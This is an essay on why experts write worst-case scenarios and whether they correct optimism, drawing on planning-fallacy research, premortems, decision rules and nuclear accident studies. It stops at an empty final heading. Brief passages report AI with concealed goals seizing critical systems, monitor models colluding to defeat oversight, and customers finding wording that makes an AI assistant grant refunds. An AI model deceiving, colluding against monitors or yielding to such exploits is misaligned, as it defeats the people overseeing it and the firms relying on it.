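# Worst-case scenarios in technology forecasting: why experts write them and whether they correct optimism

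## What a worst-case scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A worst-case scenario is a written account of the most harmful course of events that its author considers plausible, without claiming that it is likely. Governments write such scenarios to plan for pandemics, floods and power cuts, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write them about their own technology. A forecast, by contrast, is a prediction of what will happen, or an estimate of how probable something is, in a form that people can later check.

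Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) begins with the diseases that AI might cure, then deliberately turns to the "glass half empty" case, in which the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly. Paul Saffo (2025), a Silicon Valley technology forecaster, answered an expert survey about life with AI in 2035 with a list of events to watch for. He warned that parts of it were "intentionally misleading" for brevity and to provoke thought.

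Nobody can tell whether worst-case scenarios make expectations more accurate without first defining "likely", "expected" and "worst". Each word has several meanings, and people who seem to disagree about the future are sometimes just using these words differently.

### Stories and probabilities

*Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a Communications of the ACM column on the work of professional futurists, defines a scenario as, roughly, a story about what the future might look like if certain assumptions hold. According to the column, futurists usually write several scenarios based on different assumptions, do not mean any of them as forecasts, and only sometimes attach probabilities.

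*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses an existing classification of scenarios into three types. A predictive scenario describes what will happen, an explorative one what can happen, and a normative one how to reach a chosen target. A worst-case scenario is an explorative scenario limited to the most harmful possible outcomes.

Their own study illustrates how the restriction works. They asked news readers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union for a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could create "risks or negative impacts" for the news five years on. They offered a bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged on whether each was creative, specific, believable and plausible, but not on whether it was likely. The stories were gloomy because of the instructions, so they are not evidence of how gloomy the participants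 were.

In practice, scenarios and forecasts differ in how they can be tested afterwards. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it does not happen, that proves little. But about five out of a hundred such events should happen, and one can measure how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequency, which forecasters call calibration. A worst-case scenario without a probability has no equivalent test. If the bad events do not occur, its author was not wrong, because the author never said they would. A critic can still show that some step in the story could not work, but that is an argument about mechanism, which the passage of time does not settle.

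A worst-case scenario can be paired with a forecast. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials first write a worst-case scenario for each hazard, noting that it is "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". They then forecast how likely that scenario is within five years and estimate how much damage it would do.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In the profile *Paul Saffo*, Saffo insists that he forecasts rather than predicts, meaning that he maps a "cone of uncertainty" that widens the further ahead he looks. Under the definitions above, much of that is scenario writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, also blurs the distinction. It advises officials to treat AI forecasts as a way to structure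 scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls reasoning from what could happen and how bad it would be "possibilistic thinking".

### Several numbers for one delay

Even someone who deals only in probabilities has to choose which number to report. Suppose the time a team needs to build a new system follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This shape suits projects reasonably well, since completion times can't be negative and some delays are very long. If the median is 12 months and sigma, the measure of spread, is 0.6, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the median by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The team then has about a two-in-three chance of finishing between 6.6 and 21.9 months.

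| Measure | Calculation | Months | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 12 × e^(−0.6²) | 8.4 | 27% |
| Median | 12 | 12.0 | 50% |
| Expected value (mean) | 12 × e^(0.6²/2) | 14.4 | 62% |
| 95th percentile | 12 × e^(1.645 × 0.6) | 32.2 | 95% |

The mode is the peak of the curve, the most likely time. The median is the value with equal chances of the outcome falling above or below it. In a survey, the median is also the middle answer. The expected value is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability, and it lies above the median here because a few very long delays raise it. An upper percentile is a value that the outcome has only a small, stated chance of exceeding, in this case 5%.

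The common names for these numbers are ambiguous. A "best guess" may be the mode, 8.4 months, or the median, 12. To a statistician the "expected case" is the mean, 14.4 months, but a project manager who uses the phrase probably means what she expects if nothing unusual happens, which is closer to 8.4. "Worst case" often means the 95th percentile, 32.2 months, though a stricter planner might want the 99th, 48.5 months, and there is no largest value because the curve never quite reaches zero. Three colleagues who agree completely about the project could therefore report 8.4, 14.4 and 32.2 months.

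Overruns alone therefore don't show that people are too optimistic. Even without wishful thinking, a team that always promises the most likely date will be late about 73% of the time. A firm that runs many such projects and schedules each for its median duration will exceed its total planned time by about 20% on average. When overruns arise this way, forecasters can fix the problem by reporting the mean or a range, without writing a worst-case scenario.

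The worst case also depends on who is judging. For the investors, it is the late end of the curve, but for somebody who thinks the system is dangerous and wants time to prepare, it is the early end, and the corresponding figure is the 5th percentile, 4.5 months.

### How probabilities combine along a story

A scenario usually consists of several events, and the probability that they all happen can be far lower than the probability of any one of them. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of going well, the chance that all five go well is 0.8^5, or 33%. The chance that all five go badly is 0.2^5, or 0.03%.

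A best-guess scenario takes the likeliest option at each step. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the best guess is that all five succeed. This is by far the likeliest single path, at about 33%, but it is still wrong two times out of three. Each path with exactly one failure has a probability of about 8%, and the five such paths together come to 41%. A full worst case, in which every step fails, is far less likely than the best guess. Adding detail makes either kind of scenario less probable, so a marking scheme that rewards specific stories, as that of Kieslich and colleagues did, tends to reward improbable ones.

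Harm can also occur when only some of the steps go badly. The chance that at least three of the five do is 5.8%, about 180 times the chance that all of them do. The essayist at Windows on Theory calls this kind of outcome a "hot mess", in which many partial failures add up and no single event is to blame. The essayist guesses that if human-level AI turns out badly, it will be in this way. If so, the low probability of each disaster story doesn't mean that disaster is unlikely overall.

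The figure of 0.03% also depends entirely on the word "independent". Add a common cause, some event with a 5% probability that makes every step fail at once, and leave the rest as before. The chance of the full worst case becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^5 = 5.03%,

more than 150 times what it was. The chance that everything goes well hardly moves, from 33% to 31%.

The common cause also lowers each step's success rate to 76%, but that drop does not explain the risk of the full worst case. If we make the steps more reliable in ordinary conditions, so that each still succeeds 80% of the time overall, the chance of the full worst case stays at 5.0% and the chance that all goes well rises to 40%. Experts who rated each step separately would then give the same five answers with or without the common cause, and would miss its effect on both chances.

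A power outage is a real example of a common cause of failure across several systems. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national outage as low in likelihood but catastrophic in impact, because it can set off a "domino effect" through water, communications and transport. The current assessment draws on the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025.

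Windows on Theory gives an AI example of the same structure. Developers can use one AI model to monitor another. Adding monitors raises the chance of catching a failure if the models fail in unrelated ways, but it is useless if they collude. The essayist thinks current models do not collude but concedes that more capable ones might. Someone who finds a takeover story absurd and someone who finds it alarming could agree about each safeguard on its own and still disagree about whether the models would collude.

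### Who decides what is plausible

Planners work with the worst plausible case, so someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible. The worst conceivable case, in which the team in the earlier example never finishes or a new virus infects everybody, is rarely useful.

The UK government has a formal procedure for writing worst-case scenarios. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. The entries are "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which the government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) makes each risk's owner, usually a department, responsible for assessing its likelihood and impact. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires the owner's scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate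 background information. Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then review the result, partly to guard against groupthink.

The line still involves judgement. In the register's worst case for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, and the UK government acknowledges in the guide that the true share could be higher. Officials give this case a likelihood of between 5% and 25% over five years, while they put some other entries in the register below 0.2%. "Reasonable worst case" therefore covers events whose probabilities can differ more than a hundredfold, so readers can infer very little from the label alone about how worried to be.

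No authority sets the line between a worst-case scenario and a forecast, so writers on AI mostly draw it themselves, and readers may well draw it elsewhere. The essayist at Windows on Theory compares two well-known takeover stories, one from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the other *AI 2027*, and finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in what AI can do. Even so, the essayist thinks the *AI 2027* story is less likely than it once seemed, but does not fully rule it out.

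### Optimism about speed and optimism about consequences

People can be optimistic about a technology's speed, its consequences, or both. Optimism about speed means expecting a technology to arrive or improve sooner than it does. This is part of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time, cost or risk of one's own project despite knowing that similar projects overran. Optimism about consequences means expecting a technology to do more good or less harm than it does.

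A claim about speed has to specify which event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An early date for the first event could be far too optimistic for the second.

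Frightening stories about AI tend to combine rapid progress with harm. In July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which its chief scientific adviser described as "not predictions". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the mildest as a "slow burn" with little disruption and little economic gain. In the most harmful, it reports, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and has concealed goals and control over critical systems. A reader who takes that scenario seriously may become more cautious about what AI could do and also more confident that such AI is three years away.

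A hypothetical reader thinks that fast progress has a 20% chance, that it would end in disaster 10% of the time, and that slow progress would do so 1% of the time. Her overall probability of disaster is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. After reading a frightening story, she raises the 10% to 25%. If she changes nothing else, the total rises to 5.8%. But if the story also leads her to give fast progress a 50% chance, the total rises to 13%. More than two thirds of the increase from 2.8% to 13% then comes from her thinking fast progress is more likely, for which the story may have offered no evidence.

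Authors choose whether to pair highly capable AI with bad outcomes. In the same British set, misuse is widespread in the second scenario but largely under control in the third, even though AI in the third can automate most of a remote worker's tasks. The Centre for Future Generations treats the pace of progress and the concentration of power as separate assumptions in its five scenarios, which range from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff.

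Forecasters can separate a worst-case scenario from a forecast by asking a conditional question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. One can accept that figure and still think rapid progress improbable. Without the condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The difference between these answers does not measure the effect of rapid progress, because the first is a probability and the second is a median count. An expert can give "no change" as the median and still see a one-in-four chance of something much worse.

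## The case for worst cases as a correction to optimism

People who forecast their own projects tend to describe a plan that works. They are usually sincere, and each step they describe may well be likely. Defenders of worst-case scenarios conclude that asking forecasters to be realistic is not enough, and that they need to be asked separately how the project could fail. On this view, a worst-case scenario can be useful without being accurate if it supplies what the ordinary forecast leaves out, so that people who hear both form more accurate expectations.

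Most of the evidence comes from psychologists' work on the planning fallacy. They studied student essays and school textbooks, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to AI.

### Why a realistic forecast turns into a plan

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Department of Defense that they published two years later, Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy and proposed an explanation. They argued that people rely on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases. For example, a publisher predicting sales of a new novel might focus on details such as its author, style and plot, and give too little weight to how well novels of that type usually sell.

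In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that the "inside view", or reasoning only from the details of one's own plan, leads to overly optimistic forecasts because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. They trace this view to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

The inside view misleads even a planner who judges every detail correctly, because a plan made of likely steps can still be likely to fail, as in the earlier five-step example. A builder who considers late deliveries, strikes and freak weather one at a time will rightly judge each unlikely, but may never notice the chance that at least one will happen. Planners who know about this often add slack to the schedule, but Kahneman and Tversky think it is rarely enough, because people start from the original date and don't move far from it.

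Knowing about similar projects doesn't help if nobody thinks of them at the right moment. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and everyone felt that it was going well. *The outside view*, by Collins, recounts that Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, first estimated about the same completion time as everyone else. Kahneman then asked him how other teams had fared at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated his own team as slightly below average. The team delivered the textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

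Fox knew the relevant facts when he made his first estimate, yet they had no visible effect on it. This is a single anecdote, told by someone using it to illustrate a theory, but experiments with students have found much the same thing.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 1% were about past problems. The students were 84% sure, on average, that they would finish by the date they gave, but 44% did.

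When people do remember that they were late last time, they can explain it away. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who takes home a full briefcase every Friday and never gets through it. He blames last weekend on a visit from his in-laws, and since they aren't coming this weekend, he expects to finish. In the think-aloud study, students also explained one late project of their own and one of a friend's. Raters judged the reasons students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the reasons they gave for their friend's. Buehler and colleagues concede that the students may have picked occasions of their own that really were exceptional.

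### What happened when students predicted the worst

Buehler and colleagues also tested the effect of asking people directly for a worst case. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted, as accurately as possible, when the thesis would be ready. Each also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in. On average, the students took 55.5 days.

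| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average error in days, early or late | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all goes well | 27.4 | 28.2 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 22.6 | 29.7% |
| If all goes badly | 48.6 | 23.2 | 48.7% |

The best estimate was only 6.5 days later than the best case and almost 15 days earlier than the worst case. Students who were trying to be accurate therefore gave a date close to when they would finish if nothing went wrong. Defenders of worst cases need this result because it suggests that telling people to be realistic is nearly the same as telling them to assume all goes well.

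The students' worst cases were also too mild. Nearly everyone should finish by their worst-case date, but just over half of these students missed theirs, so the dates were more like median estimates. The average gap of 6.9 days between the worst-case date and the actual one could be due to chance in so small a group. But even if the true gap were zero, the worst-case dates would only match the average outcome, and they should be much later than that.

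Kahneman and Tversky report the same pattern in numerical estimates. In many studies, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but more than 25% of the ranges missed it, instead of the expected 2%. Telling people to widen their ranges did little good. According to Kahneman and Tversky, one cause is that people settle on a best guess first and then choose extremes too close to it.

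The students can't have taken "worst case" literally, as never finishing the thesis, since they answered with dates about seven weeks away. They more likely had in mind a bad but believable run of luck, and people should seldom miss a date chosen on that basis. Yet 15 of the 33 who finished missed theirs. The other four of the 37 had still not finished two semesters later, when the records stopped. The averages leave them out, so the true delay was longer than 55.5 days suggests. If the question had been about the literal worst case, any date would have been too early and the result would be trivial. Anyone who asks for a worst case should therefore say how bad an outcome counts, as the UK government tries to do with its "reasonable" worst cases.

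Asking for the worst case made the students less biased but no more accurate, which is less encouraging for the defenders. The best estimates were off by an average of 22.6 days, all but about half a day of it from finishing late. The worst-case dates were off by 23.2 days, about 15 from finishing late and 8 from finishing early. Some students had become far too gloomy and others were still too hopeful, and these errors partly cancelled out. That helps a coordinator who wants to know when the whole class will be done, but not a supervisor who wants to know about one student.

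A defender of worst-case scenarios can reply that these students only named a date. Nobody asked them to describe what would go wrong, and writing that down might have made them think harder. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, designed an exercise that asks people for such a description.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout drawn from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, describes the procedure. Suppose a phone company is about to launch an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills and can issue refunds.

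1. **Know the plan.** Everyone reads the launch plan beforehand. The meeting takes about an hour, and each person has some paper.
2. **Imagine a fiasco.** The leader claims to look into a crystal ball and see that the launch was a complete and embarrassing failure. The crystal ball doesn't reveal why. In this case, the company withdrew the assistant after six months and its customers are furious.
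3. **Write down the reasons.** Each person has three minutes to list every cause they can think of, working alone. An engineer writes that the team had tested the assistant only on old, tidy questions. The head of customer service writes that the staff who used to catch mistakes had moved to other jobs. A lawyer writes that the assistant promised refunds that the contract didn't allow, and someone from security that customers had found a form of words that always produced a refund.
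4. **Combine the lists.** Each person reads out one item, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. They keep going round the room until nobody has anything left.
5. **Return to the plan.** The team deals with the two or three most worrying items at once. Here it might require a person to approve any refund above £20 and keep the experienced staff in place until the summer. It schedules another meeting for the rest.
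6. **Review the list.** The team takes the list out again every three or four months, to check whether any of the problems have started to appear.

According to the handout, Klein thinks that people asked what could go wrong still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, so they hold back. When they are told to take the failure as given, their only task is to explain it.

The exercise is also meant to make it easier for people to raise problems. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* points out that a team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, so anyone who raises problems then can seem obstructive and disloyal. Open University Business School's *The pre-mortem mindset* adds that early success makes this worse, because people take it as proof that their assumptions were right. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed and asks why, so a person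 who names a cause is doing what the leader asked. In the example above, the head of customer service may have worried about the staffing for weeks without wanting to be the one who delayed the launch.

In an example from McKinsey Quarterly, a technology company held a premortem before building a data-analysis system for an aviation programme. The project leader spoke first, to show that candour was safe. The biggest problems the team raised were organisational, such as getting senior managers to sign things off and persuading people to learn a new system. Team members could have known about these problems all along, which fits the idea that silence was part of the problem. McDermott (2023) took part in one of Klein's premortems as a new graduate at Klein's company, and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to prove that she belonged. That pressure gave her a reason to find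 fault with the plan, though in an ordinary meeting it might have led her to praise it.

At the end of the hour, the phone company has a different and perhaps better plan, but no new forecast. Nobody has said how likely the refund trick is, or whether the launch date should move. *Planning 101*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction. It says that imagining failures helps people find and fix them, while comparison with past projects helps people rescale their estimates. The handout says that premortems also help prevent overconfidence, but that claim has to be tested by experiment.

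A published worst-case scenario, like a premortem, lets its author raise a fear without having to defend it as a prediction. But most readers of a public scenario about AI can't change the plan, and they may not even have a plan in common. The scenario can only work for them by changing what they expect, and premortems were not designed mainly to do that.

### Forecasts from people who need approval

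So far we have assumed that forecasters are honest. But many forecasts come from people who need approval from someone, such as an investor or a minister, and who benefit from an optimistic forecast. Buehler and colleagues note that the backers of large public works may deliberately understate cost and time to win political approval. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics. He put the cost of the whole event at $120 million and said that it could "no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". The roof alone cost $120 million and was not ready until 1989.

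If the public hears mainly from promoters, its view will be too optimistic even if it discounts their claims a little. A deliberately pessimistic account then supplies the side they leave out, much as a defence lawyer does at a trial, and it needn't be balanced because the promoters' account isn't.

Promoters' incentives can't fully explain optimism, though. Kahneman and Tversky observe that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it. In another study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the purpose was to check how accurate their predictions were. If the students had been showing off, this should have made them more careful, but their predictions were as optimistic as the other students'. They predicted that schoolwork would take 5.8 days on average, and it took 10.7.

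Sincere and strategic optimism need different remedies. A team that has overlooked its problems can hold a premortem. A promoter who is hiding problems will produce a mild worst case if asked for one, so the worst case has to come from someone with nothing to gain from the project.

Outsiders tend to be more pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues gave 41 students a one-hour computer assignment, which the students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days. Other students, who read about them and predicted on their behalf, said 8.5 days. The true average was 6.8 days, so averaging the two groups' predictions to get 7 days would have roughly corrected the first group's optimism. But the outsiders were giving their best estimate rather than a worst case, and it may be luck that the two errors were of similar size. A reader who hears one promoter and one pessimist can't know whether their exaggerations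 are equally large.

Pessimists have incentives too, since alarming stories attract readers and sometimes funding. A frightening story about AI may even help those promoting the technology, because it often implies that AI will soon be extraordinarily capable, which may appeal to some investors.

### Predicting from similar past projects

The main rival to writing worst cases is reference class forecasting, which means predicting a project's result from the results of similar past projects. Kahneman and Tversky set out a version of it in their report. The forecaster picks a class of comparable cases and finds out how they turned out, then makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand. Next comes an estimate of how good such guesses usually are, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Finally, the forecaster moves the guess towards the class average:

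corrected estimate = class average + accuracy × (guess − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, and books of that type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so they convert this into an accuracy of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

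The phone company could do the same with its launch date. Suppose the team expects to be ready in 6 months, comparable launches took 12 months on average, and the firm can predict which of two launches will be faster 70% of the time. The accuracy is 0.4, and the forecast is 12 + 0.4 × (6 − 12), or 9.6 months. If the firm can't tell fast launches from slow ones at all, the forecast is 12 months.

The great strength of this procedure, according to its advocates, is that nobody has to imagine a disaster. Kahneman and Tversky say explicitly that forecasters using it don't try to define how a plan might fail. The record of past launches already reflects every strike, resignation and software fault that delayed them, including those no scenario writer would have thought of. It also shows how often such things happened. *Planning Fallacy* bluntly advises believing the resulting estimate, even though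 it will sound "hideously long" and take no account of why the project is special.

The textbook story supports this method better than it supports worst cases. Kahneman asked Fox how long other teams had taken, rather than asking him to imagine a catastrophe, and the answer was about right. But the team couldn't tell from the figures what to do differently. A team that learns that 40% of similar projects collapse still has to work out what would make its own collapse, and a premortem helps more with that.

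An experiment by Buehler and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell which remedy corrects optimism. They gave 123 students the same computer assignment, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group just predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how they might finish that late.

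Recalling the past made almost no difference by itself. That group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, while the group that only predicted expected 5.5 and took 6.8. The students who also wrote the story predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, against 29% of those who only predicted. These students had both a date taken from past cases and a gloomy story that led up to it, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which helped, because no group wrote a gloomy story without reference to the past. As with the theses, the bias disappeared but the average size of the errors didn't shrink.

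The same experiment illustrates a limit of reference class forecasting, which depends on accurate data and on past cases that resemble the new one. The students remembered finishing past work about one day before the deadline, but they finished this assignment several days before it. A forecast based on those memories would have been much too pessimistic.

A new technology may have no suitable reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the date of a cure for leukaemia and the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as examples of essentially unique problems. They suggest that forecasters can sometimes solve this by predicting a different quantity. The total costs of development projects in different technologies may have little in common, but forecasters can still compare the percentage by which each project went over budget.

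That method could work for an AI company's own schedule, since many earlier software projects overran by measurable amounts. The correction would move the predicted arrival of human-level AI later, whereas the most alarming AI stories assume it will come sooner. The method works much less well for predicting how much harm human-level AI might do. Comparing it with electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet gives a different answer each time, and there may be no right comparison among them.

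Writing a worst case seems hardest to replace here, where there is no record to consult. Kahneman and Tversky note that experts usually assume normal conditions without saying so, and that if a war or a depression intervenes they will say that "all bets are off". Writing a scenario can make them drop that assumption and describe what happens next. But we know that people are too optimistic about theses and textbooks because we can compare what they expected with what happened. Nobody can yet make that comparison for human-level AI, so a worst case might be correcting an error that its readers haven't made.

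## The case for worst cases when the stakes are unequal

The second argument for worst-case scenarios is that a rare disaster can be bad enough to outweigh every likely outcome, so people should think about it even if their forecasts are unbiased. A homeowner who knows that her house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year still buys insurance, because a fire would cost her so much more than the premium.

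### Release or delay

A company has to decide whether to release a new system now or delay it for more tests. If it releases now, it has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 20,000. If it delays, it gains 60 for certain.

The median outcome of releasing is a gain of 100, so a company that plans around the median will release, and 99 times out of 100 it will be glad that it did. But the expected value of releasing is

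0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101,

which is much worse than 60. The company can reach the wrong decision without making any mistake in its forecast, just by looking at the middle of the distribution.

Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of releasing is a loss of 20,000 and the worst result of delaying is a gain of 60, so delay is also the better choice under maximin. Unlike expected value, maximin does not depend on probability, so the two rules lead to different choices once the disaster becomes unlikely enough.

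| Chance of disaster | Expected value of releasing | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −101 | Delay | Delay |
| 0.5% | −0.5 | Delay | Delay |
| 0.2% | 59.8 | Delay, barely | Delay |
| 0.1% | 79.9 | Release | Delay |
| 0.01% | 98.0 | Release | Delay |

If p is the chance of disaster, releasing is worth 100 − 20,100p, which equals 60 when p is 40/20,100, or just under 0.2%. A worst-case scenario about the release could be worded identically for every row of the table, so the company can't decide what to do from the scenario alone unless it has already chosen to follow maximin.

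Writing the story can still improve the decision by showing that the loss would be larger than anyone had assumed or, like a premortem, by suggesting a precaution. Suppose the company finds a safeguard that costs 10 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Releasing with the safeguard is then worth 79.9 − 10, or 69.9, which is worth more than delaying.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends a similar division of labour for companies trying to build human-level AI. It suggests scenario analysis for identifying risks, other techniques for estimating how likely the risks are, and others again for judging whether they are acceptable. It advises companies to combine several techniques rather than rely on one.

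### Thinking through a catastrophe

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, became famous for describing nuclear war in detail. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he compared wars that would kill between 2 million and 160 million Americans, and guessed that the economy would take between one year and a century to recover. He called these outcomes "tragic but distinguishable". If people regard every nuclear war as the end of the world, they have no reason to prepare for one. But reducing a war's deaths from 40 million to 20 million would save as many lives as preventing a war that would kill 20 million. Kahn defended this work in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), arguing that refusing to imagine a war does nothing to prevent it.

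Kahn's argument supports studying a range of disasters, including some well short of the worst. His critics feared that by making nuclear war seem survivable, he made leaders more willing to risk it. If they were right, his scenarios could have made the harm they were meant to reduce more likely. The expected value of writing such scenarios depends partly on this effect, and nobody has a good way of measuring it.

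Lee Clarke makes a more general argument in *Worst Cases* (2006). He thinks officials and experts often use a low probability to end a discussion of consequences. People who live near a plant may still want to know whether they could escape a serious accident, even after being told that one is extremely unlikely. Clarke's possibilistic thinking starts from that question. He wants it to supplement probabilities rather than replace them, and he doesn't think people who worry about unlikely disasters are irrational.

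This is sensible advice for an emergency planner, who needs to know how many buses an evacuation would take. But her budget is limited, and she can't prepare for every possible disaster. To decide which to plan for first, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

### Giving the bad prognosis priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that when the future of humanity is at stake, people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of bliss. He gave several reasons. A large change has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. Evolution's mistakes are tolerable because it proceeds by small steps, but modern technology takes large ones. Technologies also gather momentum, which may make mistakes hard to correct later. Finally, he thought that nobody has the right to gamble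 with the existence of humanity, which the present generation inherited.

Jonas thought a statesman could stake a nation's future to avert a terrible evil, but not to obtain a wonderful improvement. In the release example, his rule would not apply if the loss of 20,000 bankrupted the company. If the loss meant human extinction, he would forbid the release, however small the risk, because he wanted people making such decisions to treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as if it were certain.

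Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defends a weaker rule. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. But he thinks maximin can be reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, provided that the precaution does not cost too much or create a comparable danger. He wants people to estimate probabilities where they can, and he warns against probability neglect, in which people who fear an outcome ignore how unlikely it is.

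Sunstein also gives extra weight to irreversible harms. A company can delay a system and still release it next year, but it may not be able to take the system back once it is released. The company should therefore be willing to give up something to keep its options open, much as people buy insurance.

How often people can't assign probabilities is disputed. The company in the example only needs to know whether the chance of disaster is above or below 0.2%, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. But if its experts' estimates range from one in ten to one in a million, it is more or less in the position Sunstein has in mind.

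A planner can also give large disasters extra weight while still using probabilities. Under expected value, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that each kill one. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer believed that the public minds the single large accident more. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1967 Farmer proposed limiting the probability of a radioactive release according to its size, with a stricter limit for the largest releases. His approach lets a planner be more cautious than expected value requires without forbidding everything that could go wrong.

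### The worst case for nuclear power

The American nuclear industry had an official worst-case scenario from the start. In 1957 Congress was considering a law under which the government would help compensate the victims of a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how much damage an accident could do. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated the effects of "the worst possible reactor accidents" at a typical power reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat.

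The assumptions were deliberately harsh. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reports that the imagined reactor stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes that the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and that the emergency cooling and the containment building then failed. The accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, and Time magazine reports that it could injure another 43,000 people.

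Congress was right to ask for a worst case, given its purpose. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported that private insurers had formed pools offering up to $60 million of cover per installation. The possible damage was more than 100 times as large, so the gap was obvious without a probability. But the probability matters a great deal in deciding whether to build reactors at all. The commission polled experts and described the chance as "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor per year. Wellock notes that the commission admitted nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

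The public remembered the projected deaths, and according to Time, WASH-740 probably turned more people against nuclear power than any argument from the industry's critics. The commission had Brookhaven update the study in 1965, and the results were worse only because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

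The commission hoped that probabilities would put these figures in context. One contractor, working from very little data, concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission's staff thought the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update. For the company in the release example, a chance of 1 in 500 would make the two options almost equally good, while 1 in 100 million would make release an easy choice.

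### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

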